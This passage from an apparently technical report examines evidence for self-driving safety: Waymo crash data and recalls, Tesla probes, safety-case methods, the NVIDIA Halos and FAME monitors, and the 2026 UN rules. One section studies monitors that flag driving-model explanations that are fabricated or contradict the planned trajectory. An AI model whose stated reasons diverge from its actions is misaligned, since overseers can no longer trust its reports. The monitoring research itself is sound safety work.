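A search for driverless crashes can also leave out whole companies. Waymo enters "None" as the operator type for driverless trips, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting "None" for 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company.

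Towing is a poor measure of damage because operators often tow a robotaxi that can't restart by itself, even after a light bump. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, serious reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human-driven ones. No serious reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

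Jang used a language model to classify the operators' written accounts of crashes and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one in 26 crashes, but the model's answers matched in only seven of these. Its answers apparently reflected the operators' way of describing events. Claims based only on these accounts about which vehicle struck the other are therefore less reliable than simple crash counts.

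### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. According to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the company has withdrawn a claim that its cars are already reducing fatalities. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that Waymo would need a billion miles for such a comparison.

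In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles the institute studied, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

At the same human rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A fleet half as deadly would average three, but one at the human rate would have three or fewer 15% of the time. Over a billion miles, the expected numbers would be 22 and 11, and a fleet at the human rate would have 11 or fewer less than 1% of the time. Koopman's figure is therefore about right for detecting a halving of the death rate. A larger reduction could be detected in fewer miles.

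The low rate of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since many of the same crashes cause both. But a rare fault that kills people without causing many lesser injuries could still go unnoticed.

### Why the miles don't isolate the foundation model

The crash rates apply to Waymo's whole service. Waymo says its cars combine the foundation model with lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate validation layer that can block a dangerous trajectory. Remote staff also answer the car's questions in unusual situations. A low crash rate could therefore come from an excellent model, or from a weaker one whose mistakes the other parts catch. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often the validation layer blocks a trajectory, or compare cars with and without the driving VLM. Waymo's public crash data include neither.

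The data also combine many software releases. Waymo says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain. That is a good reason to combine the serious-injury data, which include only three crashes, but it is less convincing for injuries in general. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million more by the end of June. Over those 50 million miles, human drivers would have had almost 190 injury crashes, and Waymo would have had about 34 at its average rate. Results for each quarter or major release could therefore reveal a large change.

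A carmaker that builds a system around Alpamayo can't use Waymo's record as evidence that its own car is safe. Even for Waymo's fleet, that record provides little information about rare errors that don't cause crashes, and the fleet's most persistent known failure was an error of this kind.

### The school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that similar incidents had probably happened before, given the fleet's mileage of about two million miles a week.

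Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have one function to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and another to predict what other road users intend to do. The two worked together until a software release dated 20 August changed the prediction function. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

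Waymo's engineers found in October that its vehicles were driving past stopped school buses, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. On 5 December, it announced a voluntary recall of 3,067 vehicles. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, quotes the company as saying that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". School authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend its service, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it considered the fixes sufficient.

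By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, then opened its own investigation.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

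On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

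These statements can both be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and about four more months passed before the end of March. If the violations had continued at the same rate, about two thirds would have come after the fix. A majority after the fix therefore doesn't prove that the fix had no effect, though it does show that the problem continued. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rates. The absence of citations is weaker evidence than an absence of violations, because a violation only leads to a citation if somebody records it.

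#### Tests that might have caught it

The recall report doesn't describe the tests that the August release passed, so any judgement about them is inference. A closed-loop regression test could probably have caught the original fault. The tester would place the car near a stopped school bus, keep the stop arm out for a minute, and fail the car if it moved before the arm retracted. Running the old and new software on the same scenes would show the change in behavior.

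The car often stopped correctly at first and then moved off, so a four-second test like NAVSIM's could end too early to catch the fault. The scenes would also need to vary the bus's position and the surrounding traffic, because the fault appeared only when the software classified the car as blocking someone.

Tests for the failure in the January incident need to be closer to the intervention experiments on Alpamayo. A tester could give the car a false "No" from the remote assistant while its cameras show flashing lights and an extended stop arm, and check whether it remains stopped. If one wrong answer can override what the cameras show, the remote assistant is part of the safety system, and testers need to include the assistant's errors.

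None of this could have shown up in Waymo's crash rates, because there were no crashes. The evidence came from Waymo's own monitoring, a media report and cameras on the buses.

### Closed freeway ramps

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. The incidents took place in April and May in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the software repeatedly failed to recognise the closures, and that Waymo temporarily restricted where the cars could drive.

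Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Its reassuring injury figures therefore don't apply to the freeways where the cars were making these mistakes.

Earlier tests might have found the problem, though this is also an inference. An offline test could show the model images of closed ramps and ask whether the car may enter. A closed-loop test could use a map that shows the ramp as open while signs and cones close it. Testers could vary the lighting, the number of cones and the position of the sign, and fail any run in which the car enters. Developers hope VLMs will be good at understanding temporary signs, so this would also help test what the VLM contributes.

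### A child behind a double-parked SUV

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle near an elementary school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that the crash happened during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

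This crash is almost identical to the van scene, but with many more warning signs. As in that scene, the crash alone doesn't show that the car drove badly. The most useful question is whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

Before the crash, testers could have used closed-loop tests to check whether the car slows down before any child steps out. They could have started with an ordinary street, then added the school, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars one at a time. Whether the software would have failed such a test is unknown.

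### Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies mainly on cameras. In customers' cars, it is a Level 2 feature that the driver must supervise. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. In October 2025, it opened another into traffic violations, including running red lights.

These cases can't be compared directly with Waymo's because, as Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out, a crash with a supervised system is a different kind of evidence from a crash with no driver. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100. The car will crash once in a million miles. If drivers become less attentive and catch only 95 out of 100, the crash rate is five times as high, although the software hasn't changed. This is a realistic concern,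 because IIHS warns that monitoring a Level 2 system is monotonous and that many drivers trust such systems too much.

A low crash rate for supervised driving therefore doesn't show how the software would perform alone. To find out, researchers would need to know how often drivers intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't. They could estimate the second by replaying each intervention in a closed-loop simulator, though the estimate would be subject to the limitations of simulated traffic.

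Tests with degraded images are the most obvious way to look for the poor-visibility failures. Testers could add glare, fog and dust to scenes with a pedestrian, run the scenes in closed loop, and check whether the car slows down or alerts the driver while there is still time to react. Such tests might well have exposed the problem before the crashes, though this too is inference. The tests would have to include realistic drivers, because an alert half a second before impact is too late even for an attentive driver.

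## Safety cases, onboard checkers and the approval rules of 2026

A carmaker that has tested its model offline, in simulation and on the road must still explain why the results together show the car is safe enough. It does this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Under UN rules from June 2026, many countries will require one before approving an automated driving system.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

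A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe around parked vans". Developers split it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a set of simulator runs. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to write a safety case. Claims-Argument-Evidence lists the claims, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them, while Goal Structuring Notation draws a similar structure as a diagram. Teams sometimes draw the diagram only after they have made their decisions, and a tidy diagram doesn't show that the evidence in it is good.

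Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, is meant to prevent this. It requires developers to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. They must either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also builds arguments from five kinds of step, which the table applies to the earlier calculation about pedestrians who emerge from behind vans.

| Step | Purpose | In the van example |
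|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Make a vague claim specific | "Safe around vans" becomes "at most one such collision in 20,000 hours" |
| Decomposition | Split a claim into parts | People step out at most once in 1,000 hours, and the car hits at most one in 20 of them |
| Calculation | Combine numbers | 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000 |
| Substitution | Replace a claim with a more useful one | "At most one in 20 on the road" becomes "at most one in 20 in the simulator" |
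| Evidence incorporation | Connect a claim to results | 74 simulator runs without a collision |

The substitution is the weakest step. It needs a "side claim" that simulated pedestrians are as hard to see and avoid as real ones. An obvious defeater is that the simulator may draw half-hidden people too clearly. Testers could check this by running the same detector on real images and on simulated copies of them. If it finds more people in the copies, the 74 clean runs are weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

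The statistical confidence of a safety case also falls the more test results it depends on. If it depends on five results, each with 95% confidence, the confidence in the combined claim may be as low as 75%.

Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. That goal is very ambitious for a foundation model that developers keep retraining.

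### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, is built around the safety case. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many topics that the case must address but doesn't prescribe a design or set a maximum crash rate. It also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. In the van example, an indicator could track how often people step out. If the safety case is based on this happening once in 1,000 hours and the fleet records it twice, the developer has to revise the argument even if no car has hit anyone.

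ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, brings the ISO standards together for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. According to Chen and colleagues, it extends ISO 26262 to cars in which the driver is no longer the safety fallback and incorporates the principles of ISO 21448. It treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation, in line with ISO/PAS 8800. This works well for a pedestrian detector, but the AI component in an end-to-end system does all the driving, so testing it separately is almost the same as testing the whole car.

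### How NVIDIA's Halos framework builds an argument

NVIDIA's Halos Safety Evaluation Framework has three parts: one for managing requirements and judging results, one for data, and one for simulation. Topan and colleagues follow individual safety requirements through all three. For serious collisions at intersections, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write the requirement and state how certain they need to be that the car meets it.
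2. They collect and label driving data that match customers' driving, then select the intersection scenes.
3. They run the car's software on these scenes in closed loop, and add variations such as rain or wildfire smoke.
4. Analysis programs search the runs for collisions, and people review the ones they flag.
5. Engineers judge the result and decide whether to improve the car, collect more data or restrict where the feature may operate.

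The framework requires engineers to account for errors in their tools as well as in the car. If the analysis program finds only 90% of collisions, engineers need 3.3/*r* hours without a detected collision, instead of 3/*r*, to show that the failure rate is below *r*. NVIDIA sensibly tunes its programs to flag too much rather than too little, but reviewing only the flagged runs won't reveal collisions that the programs missed, so testers also need to review a sample of the unflagged runs.

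#### Checking who bears the risk

Halos also checks for "risk transfer", in which a car meets its overall target but its failures fall mostly on one group. Topan and colleagues take an example from Philip Koopman's book *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, in which a car is safer than human drivers overall but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

Suppose human drivers hit 10 pedestrians in a million encounters, regardless of clothing. The automated car hits only five, but four of them are wearing vests, and vest wearers make up 2% of pedestrians. The car halves the total number of collisions, but it raises the risk to road workers and other vest wearers 20-fold, from one in 100,000 encounters to one in 5,000.

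Checking each group separately takes far more evidence. Showing that the car hits fewer than one in 100,000 pedestrians takes about 300,000 encounters without a collision. Showing the same for pedestrians in vests takes as many encounters with them alone, or about 15 million encounters in ordinary traffic if one pedestrian in 50 wears a vest. Simulation can supply more encounters with a particular group, but testers have to know which groups to simulate. With a foundation model, the group at risk could be defined by something nobody thought to label.

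NVIDIA reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety planning for its Level 4 system against the three ISO standards. The assessment covered management plans and the testing strategy, so it is evidence that NVIDIA planned the work properly, but not that the finished car drives safely.

### Waymo's release criteria

Halos is a general approach for carmakers, while Waymo has published the criteria it uses to decide whether its own cars are ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes readiness as an assessment of the risk that remains in a new deployment. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies twelve criteria before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and launches of new vehicles. They cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended location, has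 its known risks under control and has monitoring in place to catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board take part in the decision.

The criteria support a broader safety case. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) divides hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones. After release, crash data show whether the company's predictions were right.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of Waymo's established methods for producing this kind of evidence. The company runs a candidate release through a set of simulated scenarios, scores each scenario for collisions and serious injuries, and compares the combined results with its acceptance criteria. Its report on the release also explains how the new ODD and the scenarios differ from earlier ones. Combined results can hide risk transfer between groups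 of road users, so an outsider would want separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and others.

Waymo's criteria are more useful than Halos for understanding how a company approves a release, because they specify the decisions and the people responsible. Halos is more explicit about statistics. *Safe to Deploy* gives no numerical thresholds, so readers can't tell how close a release came to failing. The release behind Waymo's school-bus violations came three months after the criteria paper and presumably went through this kind of review. The violations show that a release can pass a broad review with a serious fault in one behaviour, though one such failure doesn't discredit the criteria.

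### Can an independent checker carry the safety claim?

Developers could avoid much of the difficulty of testing a foundation model if a small, simple program could reject every dangerous trajectory the model proposed. They would then need strong evidence for the program and much weaker evidence for the model. ISO 26262 already allows a similar division. Engineers can split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, and one may carry the full ASIL D while the other needs only ordinary quality management.

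Waymo's onboard validation layer is a checker of this general type. How much of the safety claim it can support depends on where it gets its information. A checker that uses the main system's object list will approve a trajectory through a pedestrian who is missing from that list. A checker with its own lidar processing is more likely to detect the pedestrian, although heavy rain might affect both systems at once.

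In the van scene, a car travelling at 40 km/h cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who appears 8 metres ahead, even with perfect detection. A useful checker therefore has to limit the speed beforehand. With the same delay and braking as before, the car can stop within 8 metres from about 34 km/h and within 5 metres from about 26 km/h. A checker could enforce such a limit wherever a parked vehicle blocks the view, without recognising any people.

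Engineers can verify this rule far more easily than a neural network, but someone still has to choose the distance. If the car must be able to stop within 2 metres, it will have to crawl along every street with parked vans at no more than 15 km/h. The argument for the checker therefore depends on the same judgement about reasonable caution as the choice of a reference driver.

#### FAME

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a checker called FAME that watches a pedestrian detector for confident or unstable errors. Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a mathematical language for how measurements may change over time. One of the paper's examples is

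*G*((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) → *F*₍₀,₀.₁₎(confidence > 0.8))

Here *G* means "always" and *F* means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". The rule requires the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres. A program turns the rule into a small monitor. If the detector breaks the rule, the car can slow down, switch to a backup system or make a controlled stop.

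Yang and Wang tested FAME in CARLA on the YOLOv4 detector. The rule required a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 metres in front of the car. In 100 runs with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any internal warning, and FAME caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. The monitor needed less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

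These results are encouraging for such a lightweight program, but the detection rate of 93.5% is based on only 31 failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. The researchers also counted a failure whenever the detector broke the same rule that FAME was enforcing, so the rate doesn't measure how many collisions the monitor would prevent. The absence of false alarms in 100 runs is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% per run, which would be far too high if each alarm made the car brake hard.

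In both missed cases, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian a "statue". A simulator can check this because it stores the true identity of every object, but a car on the road would need a second source of information about what the object is.

The van scene is hard for FAME for a similar reason. In one test with glare, FAME flagged the sudden disappearance of a pedestrian it had been tracking. A person stepping out from behind a van has no earlier track, so if the detector never recognises them, FAME has no disappearance to flag. FAME also needs a detector's labels and confidence scores, so an end-to-end model that produces only a trajectory would need a separate detector for FAME to monitor.

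#### Comparing Alpamayo's words with its plans

A VLA may also output text describing its intended actions, which provides another signal to check. *Drive the Thoughts* tested monitors that look for conflicts between this text and the planned trajectory. The researchers collected 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation and judged by hand whether each reason was true to the scene, safe and logical.

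A third of the reasons failed at least one of these tests, usually because they described something that wasn't there or that the images didn't support. Reasons for staying in the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

They then tested the monitors on the 100 reliable reasons, each paired with a trajectory. In 26 of these pairs, the trajectory didn't match the text. The simplest monitor translated the text and trajectory into fixed labels and compared them. The others used an AI model to judge the match, either from the raw trajectory alone or with added lane information. The lane matters because the path of a car following a bend to the right can seem to contradict its instruction to nudge left.

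The table shows some of the results. *F*₁ combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of mismatches the monitor found. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | *F*₁ for mismatches | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 0.38 | 2 | 20 |
| Raw trajectory, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 5 | 28 |
| With lane, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 7 | 32 |
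| With lane, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 |

Giving the judge lane information helped more than using a stronger judge. The small Qwen model with lane information was better at finding mismatches than Claude Opus 5.5 without it. A simple baseline monitor that raised an alarm whenever another road user was within reach in the next two seconds flagged only four of the nine unsafe plans and had 33 false alarms.

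A mismatch between the reason and the plan is a useful warning. When the reason was reliable, 27% of the plans that didn't match it were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. But the best monitor raised an alarm on a fifth of the safe plans. Alpamayo is meant to produce ten plans a second, so a car that drove like these samples would get about two false alarms every second. The system could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but that would leave less time to brake.

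The test also excluded the unreliable reasons, which accompanied eight of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set. Researchers could not remove such reasons beforehand in a car on the road. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitors flagged between seven and ten, depending on the judge.

None of these checkers can support the whole safety claim for a foundation-model driver. FAME and the text monitor are best used as additional warnings. A speed rule based on what the car can't see is a stronger candidate for the van scene because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the danger. However, it covers only the kind of danger it was designed for.

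### Should the driving model be purely end-to-end?

Waymo considers a purely end-to-end system insufficient for driving without a human. Its system keeps an explicit list of objects, which an onboard checker can also use. Tesla and the British company Wayve are among the developers that favour end-to-end driving.

According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a Japanese paper for UN regulators gives two main reasons for the end-to-end approach: it can respond more flexibly to traffic, and it costs less to deploy because it relies less on detailed maps. The paper also acknowledges the black-box and reproducibility problems, and warns that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

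Chen and colleagues, including one from Wayve, apply Assurance 2.0 to an end-to-end car. They divide the argument by the stages of development (requirements, testing and the period after release) instead of by the parts of the software, so they don't need to find separate functions inside the network. At each stage, their template prompts developers to consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment, a checklist that comes from factory quality control.

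The template is a practical way to organise a large argument, but presenting it as a way to identify a complete set of safety arguments goes too far. A team can fill in every heading and still overlook a hazard, such as a child on a scooter. Evidence that the team trained the model carefully also does not replace evidence of how the model behaves.

The two sides differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Developers can add an external checker to an end-to-end model, although a checker with its own sensors and list of objects brings back part of the older design. In a safety case, Waymo has the better argument, because its system represents objects explicitly, which allows tests that can't be run on an end-to-end system. This doesn't prove that Waymo's cars drive better, and the public crash data can't show whether they do.

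### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. It adopted the same requirements under two treaties because governments belong to different ones. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that 12 parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for the GTR, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

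The rules cover Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so they don't apply to supervised features like the one in Tesla customers' cars.

#### What a manufacturer has to show

The draft's driving requirements are broad. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft set no numerical performance limits and required no particular technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

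A manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the car's whole life, with regular internal and external audits. Auditors can confirm that a company retests its model after every update, but they can't tell from the procedure alone whether the retest would catch a new fault.

The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but the rules don't specify how to define one. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain their own method, without favouring any single approach. One company could therefore compare its car with a driver who passes the van at 40 km/h, and another with a driver who slows to 20 km/h. Approval authorities will have to look closely at which driver each manufacturer chooses.

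#### Simulation, track and road tests

Manufacturers have to support the safety case with simulation, track tests and tests on public roads. Simulation lets them run a large number of tests. Track tests let engineers stage a dangerous event with the real car, including its cameras, computer and brakes. Road tests show how the car handles unscripted traffic.

For the van scene, testers can park a van on a track and pull a soft dummy into the car's path. This would quickly show whether the real car brakes less sharply than the simulated one. But a track offers too few runs to measure rare failures. After 30 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 10%. A dummy on an empty track may also look different to a VLM from a person on a busy street. Testers can best use these 30 runs by repeating them in the simulator and comparing the results. If they match, thousands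 of further simulated runs become more believable.

The rules require evidence that the simulation is credible. A late amendment to the GTR, described by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. Topan and colleagues organise such evidence under five headings: the intended use, the people and data behind the tools, whether the software works correctly, whether its results match physical tests, and a final judgement on whether the tools suit the claim. A simulator found credible for motorway lane changes may still be unsuitable for testing how a vehicle responds to half-hidden pedestrians.

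Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. According to proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor may choose scenarios based on the system's description and the manufacturer's claims, and test inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. If a manufacturer claims its car slows for parked vans, the assessor could change the van's colour, its position and the lighting. A model that has learned only the manufacturer's test scenes might fail such a test.

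A British paper from September, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessing them.

#### After approval

Manufacturers must monitor their cars on the road, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Monitoring could reveal faults that don't cause crashes, such as driving past a stopped school bus, if manufacturers check for them.

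The European Commission has studied measurements that could give earlier warnings. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, it tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study of human drivers. When one random crash was compared with one random stretch of normal driving, the crash could be correctly identified about 88% of the time from the distance to the vehicle ahead, and about 83% of the time from the time to collision. These measurements are useful for detecting tailgating and late braking, but less useful for detecting a sudden failure to recognise a person.

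The cars also need a recorder for safety-relevant data. To reproduce a decision by a model such as Alpamayo, investigators would need the camera images, the exact software version and the random seed.

#### When the rules take effect

Reports of the vote differed on when the regulation would enter into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month away, while a UN official quoted by CTV News expected January 2027. The official was right about Regulation No. 185. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation becomes binding at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members, meaning at least 13, object.

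WP.29 entered the GTR in its global registry on the day of the vote, but the GTR has no legal force in a country until that country puts it into national law.

The official guidance may arrive after the first applications for approval. WP.29 plans to consider adopting it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). For at least a few weeks, authorities could be judging safety cases under a binding regulation with only draft guidance on how to interpret it.

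#### End-to-end systems come next

The rules don't yet contain special requirements for end-to-end AI. In October 2026, Japan proposed that regulators identify the problems specific to these systems, discuss possible requirements and then amend the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for the next phase is due to hold its first meeting on 7 December and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

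The Netherlands has proposed an audited management system for AI that would cover data, training, testing and changes, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. This would spare companies a lot of repeated paperwork, but authorities would rely heavily on each company's own tests after retraining. An authority should at least be able to see which behaviours got worse.

Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car. This would suit a company that supplies one system to several carmakers, because an authority could avoid assessing the same system again for each car. The British paper also warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Carmakers that build on someone else's foundation model already face similar problems.

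### The United States, the EU and China

The GTR doesn't change US law by itself. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which must be specific and objective. A flexible safety case fits poorly into that system. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and testing methods. It is taking comments until July 2027. In Congress, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

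The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that they too define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The review criticises them for leaving unclear how developers should deal with aspects of safety that overall accident statistics don't capture, such as risk transfer.

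China has drafted a mandatory national standard that sets more detailed requirements than the GTR for Levels 3 and 4 and adds standardised test scenarios. By June 2026 it was awaiting approval, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) report *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). Shared scenarios would make cars easier to compare, but developers could train their models to do well on them, so authorities would still need some tests that companies haven't seen.

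### What the older standards demand and what developers can offer

Whichever of these rules applies, much of the evidence in a safety case will still come from work under the ISO standards. The table compares the standards' main requirements with the evidence that the developer of a foundation-model system can realistically provide.

| Demand | Available evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262: trace safety requirements down to components | Requirements and tests for sensors, brakes, any checker, and the model's inputs and outputs | Engineers can't trace "stop for pedestrians" to particular weights in the network |
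| ISO 26262: show how thoroughly tests exercise the software | Coverage of scenarios and combinations of conditions | There is no accepted level of coverage that counts as enough |
| ISO 26262: control changes | Repeated offline and closed-loop tests after each retraining | Behaviour outside the tests may have changed |
| ISO 26262: keep elements independent if they share a safety requirement | A checker with its own sensors and rules | Both systems may fail in the same scene, and developers rarely publish how often this happens |
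| ISO 21448: find triggering conditions | Scenario searches, edited images and fleet records | Nobody can list everything in an image or instruction that might trigger a failure |
| ISO 21448: meet a target for remaining risk | Road driving combined with weighted simulation | Fatality rates are out of reach before release, and simulators may be wrong about rare scenes |
| ISO 21448: monitor cars in use | Crash reports, near misses and records of traffic violations | Errors that cause no crash can go unrecorded |
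| ISO/PAS 8800: link training data to safety requirements | Records of the driving data used for fine-tuning | Pretraining data have no such links |
| ISO/PAS 8800: justify the safety of the AI system in an argument | A safety case with test results, intervention experiments and answers to known defeaters | Developers can't show that they have thought of every important defeater |
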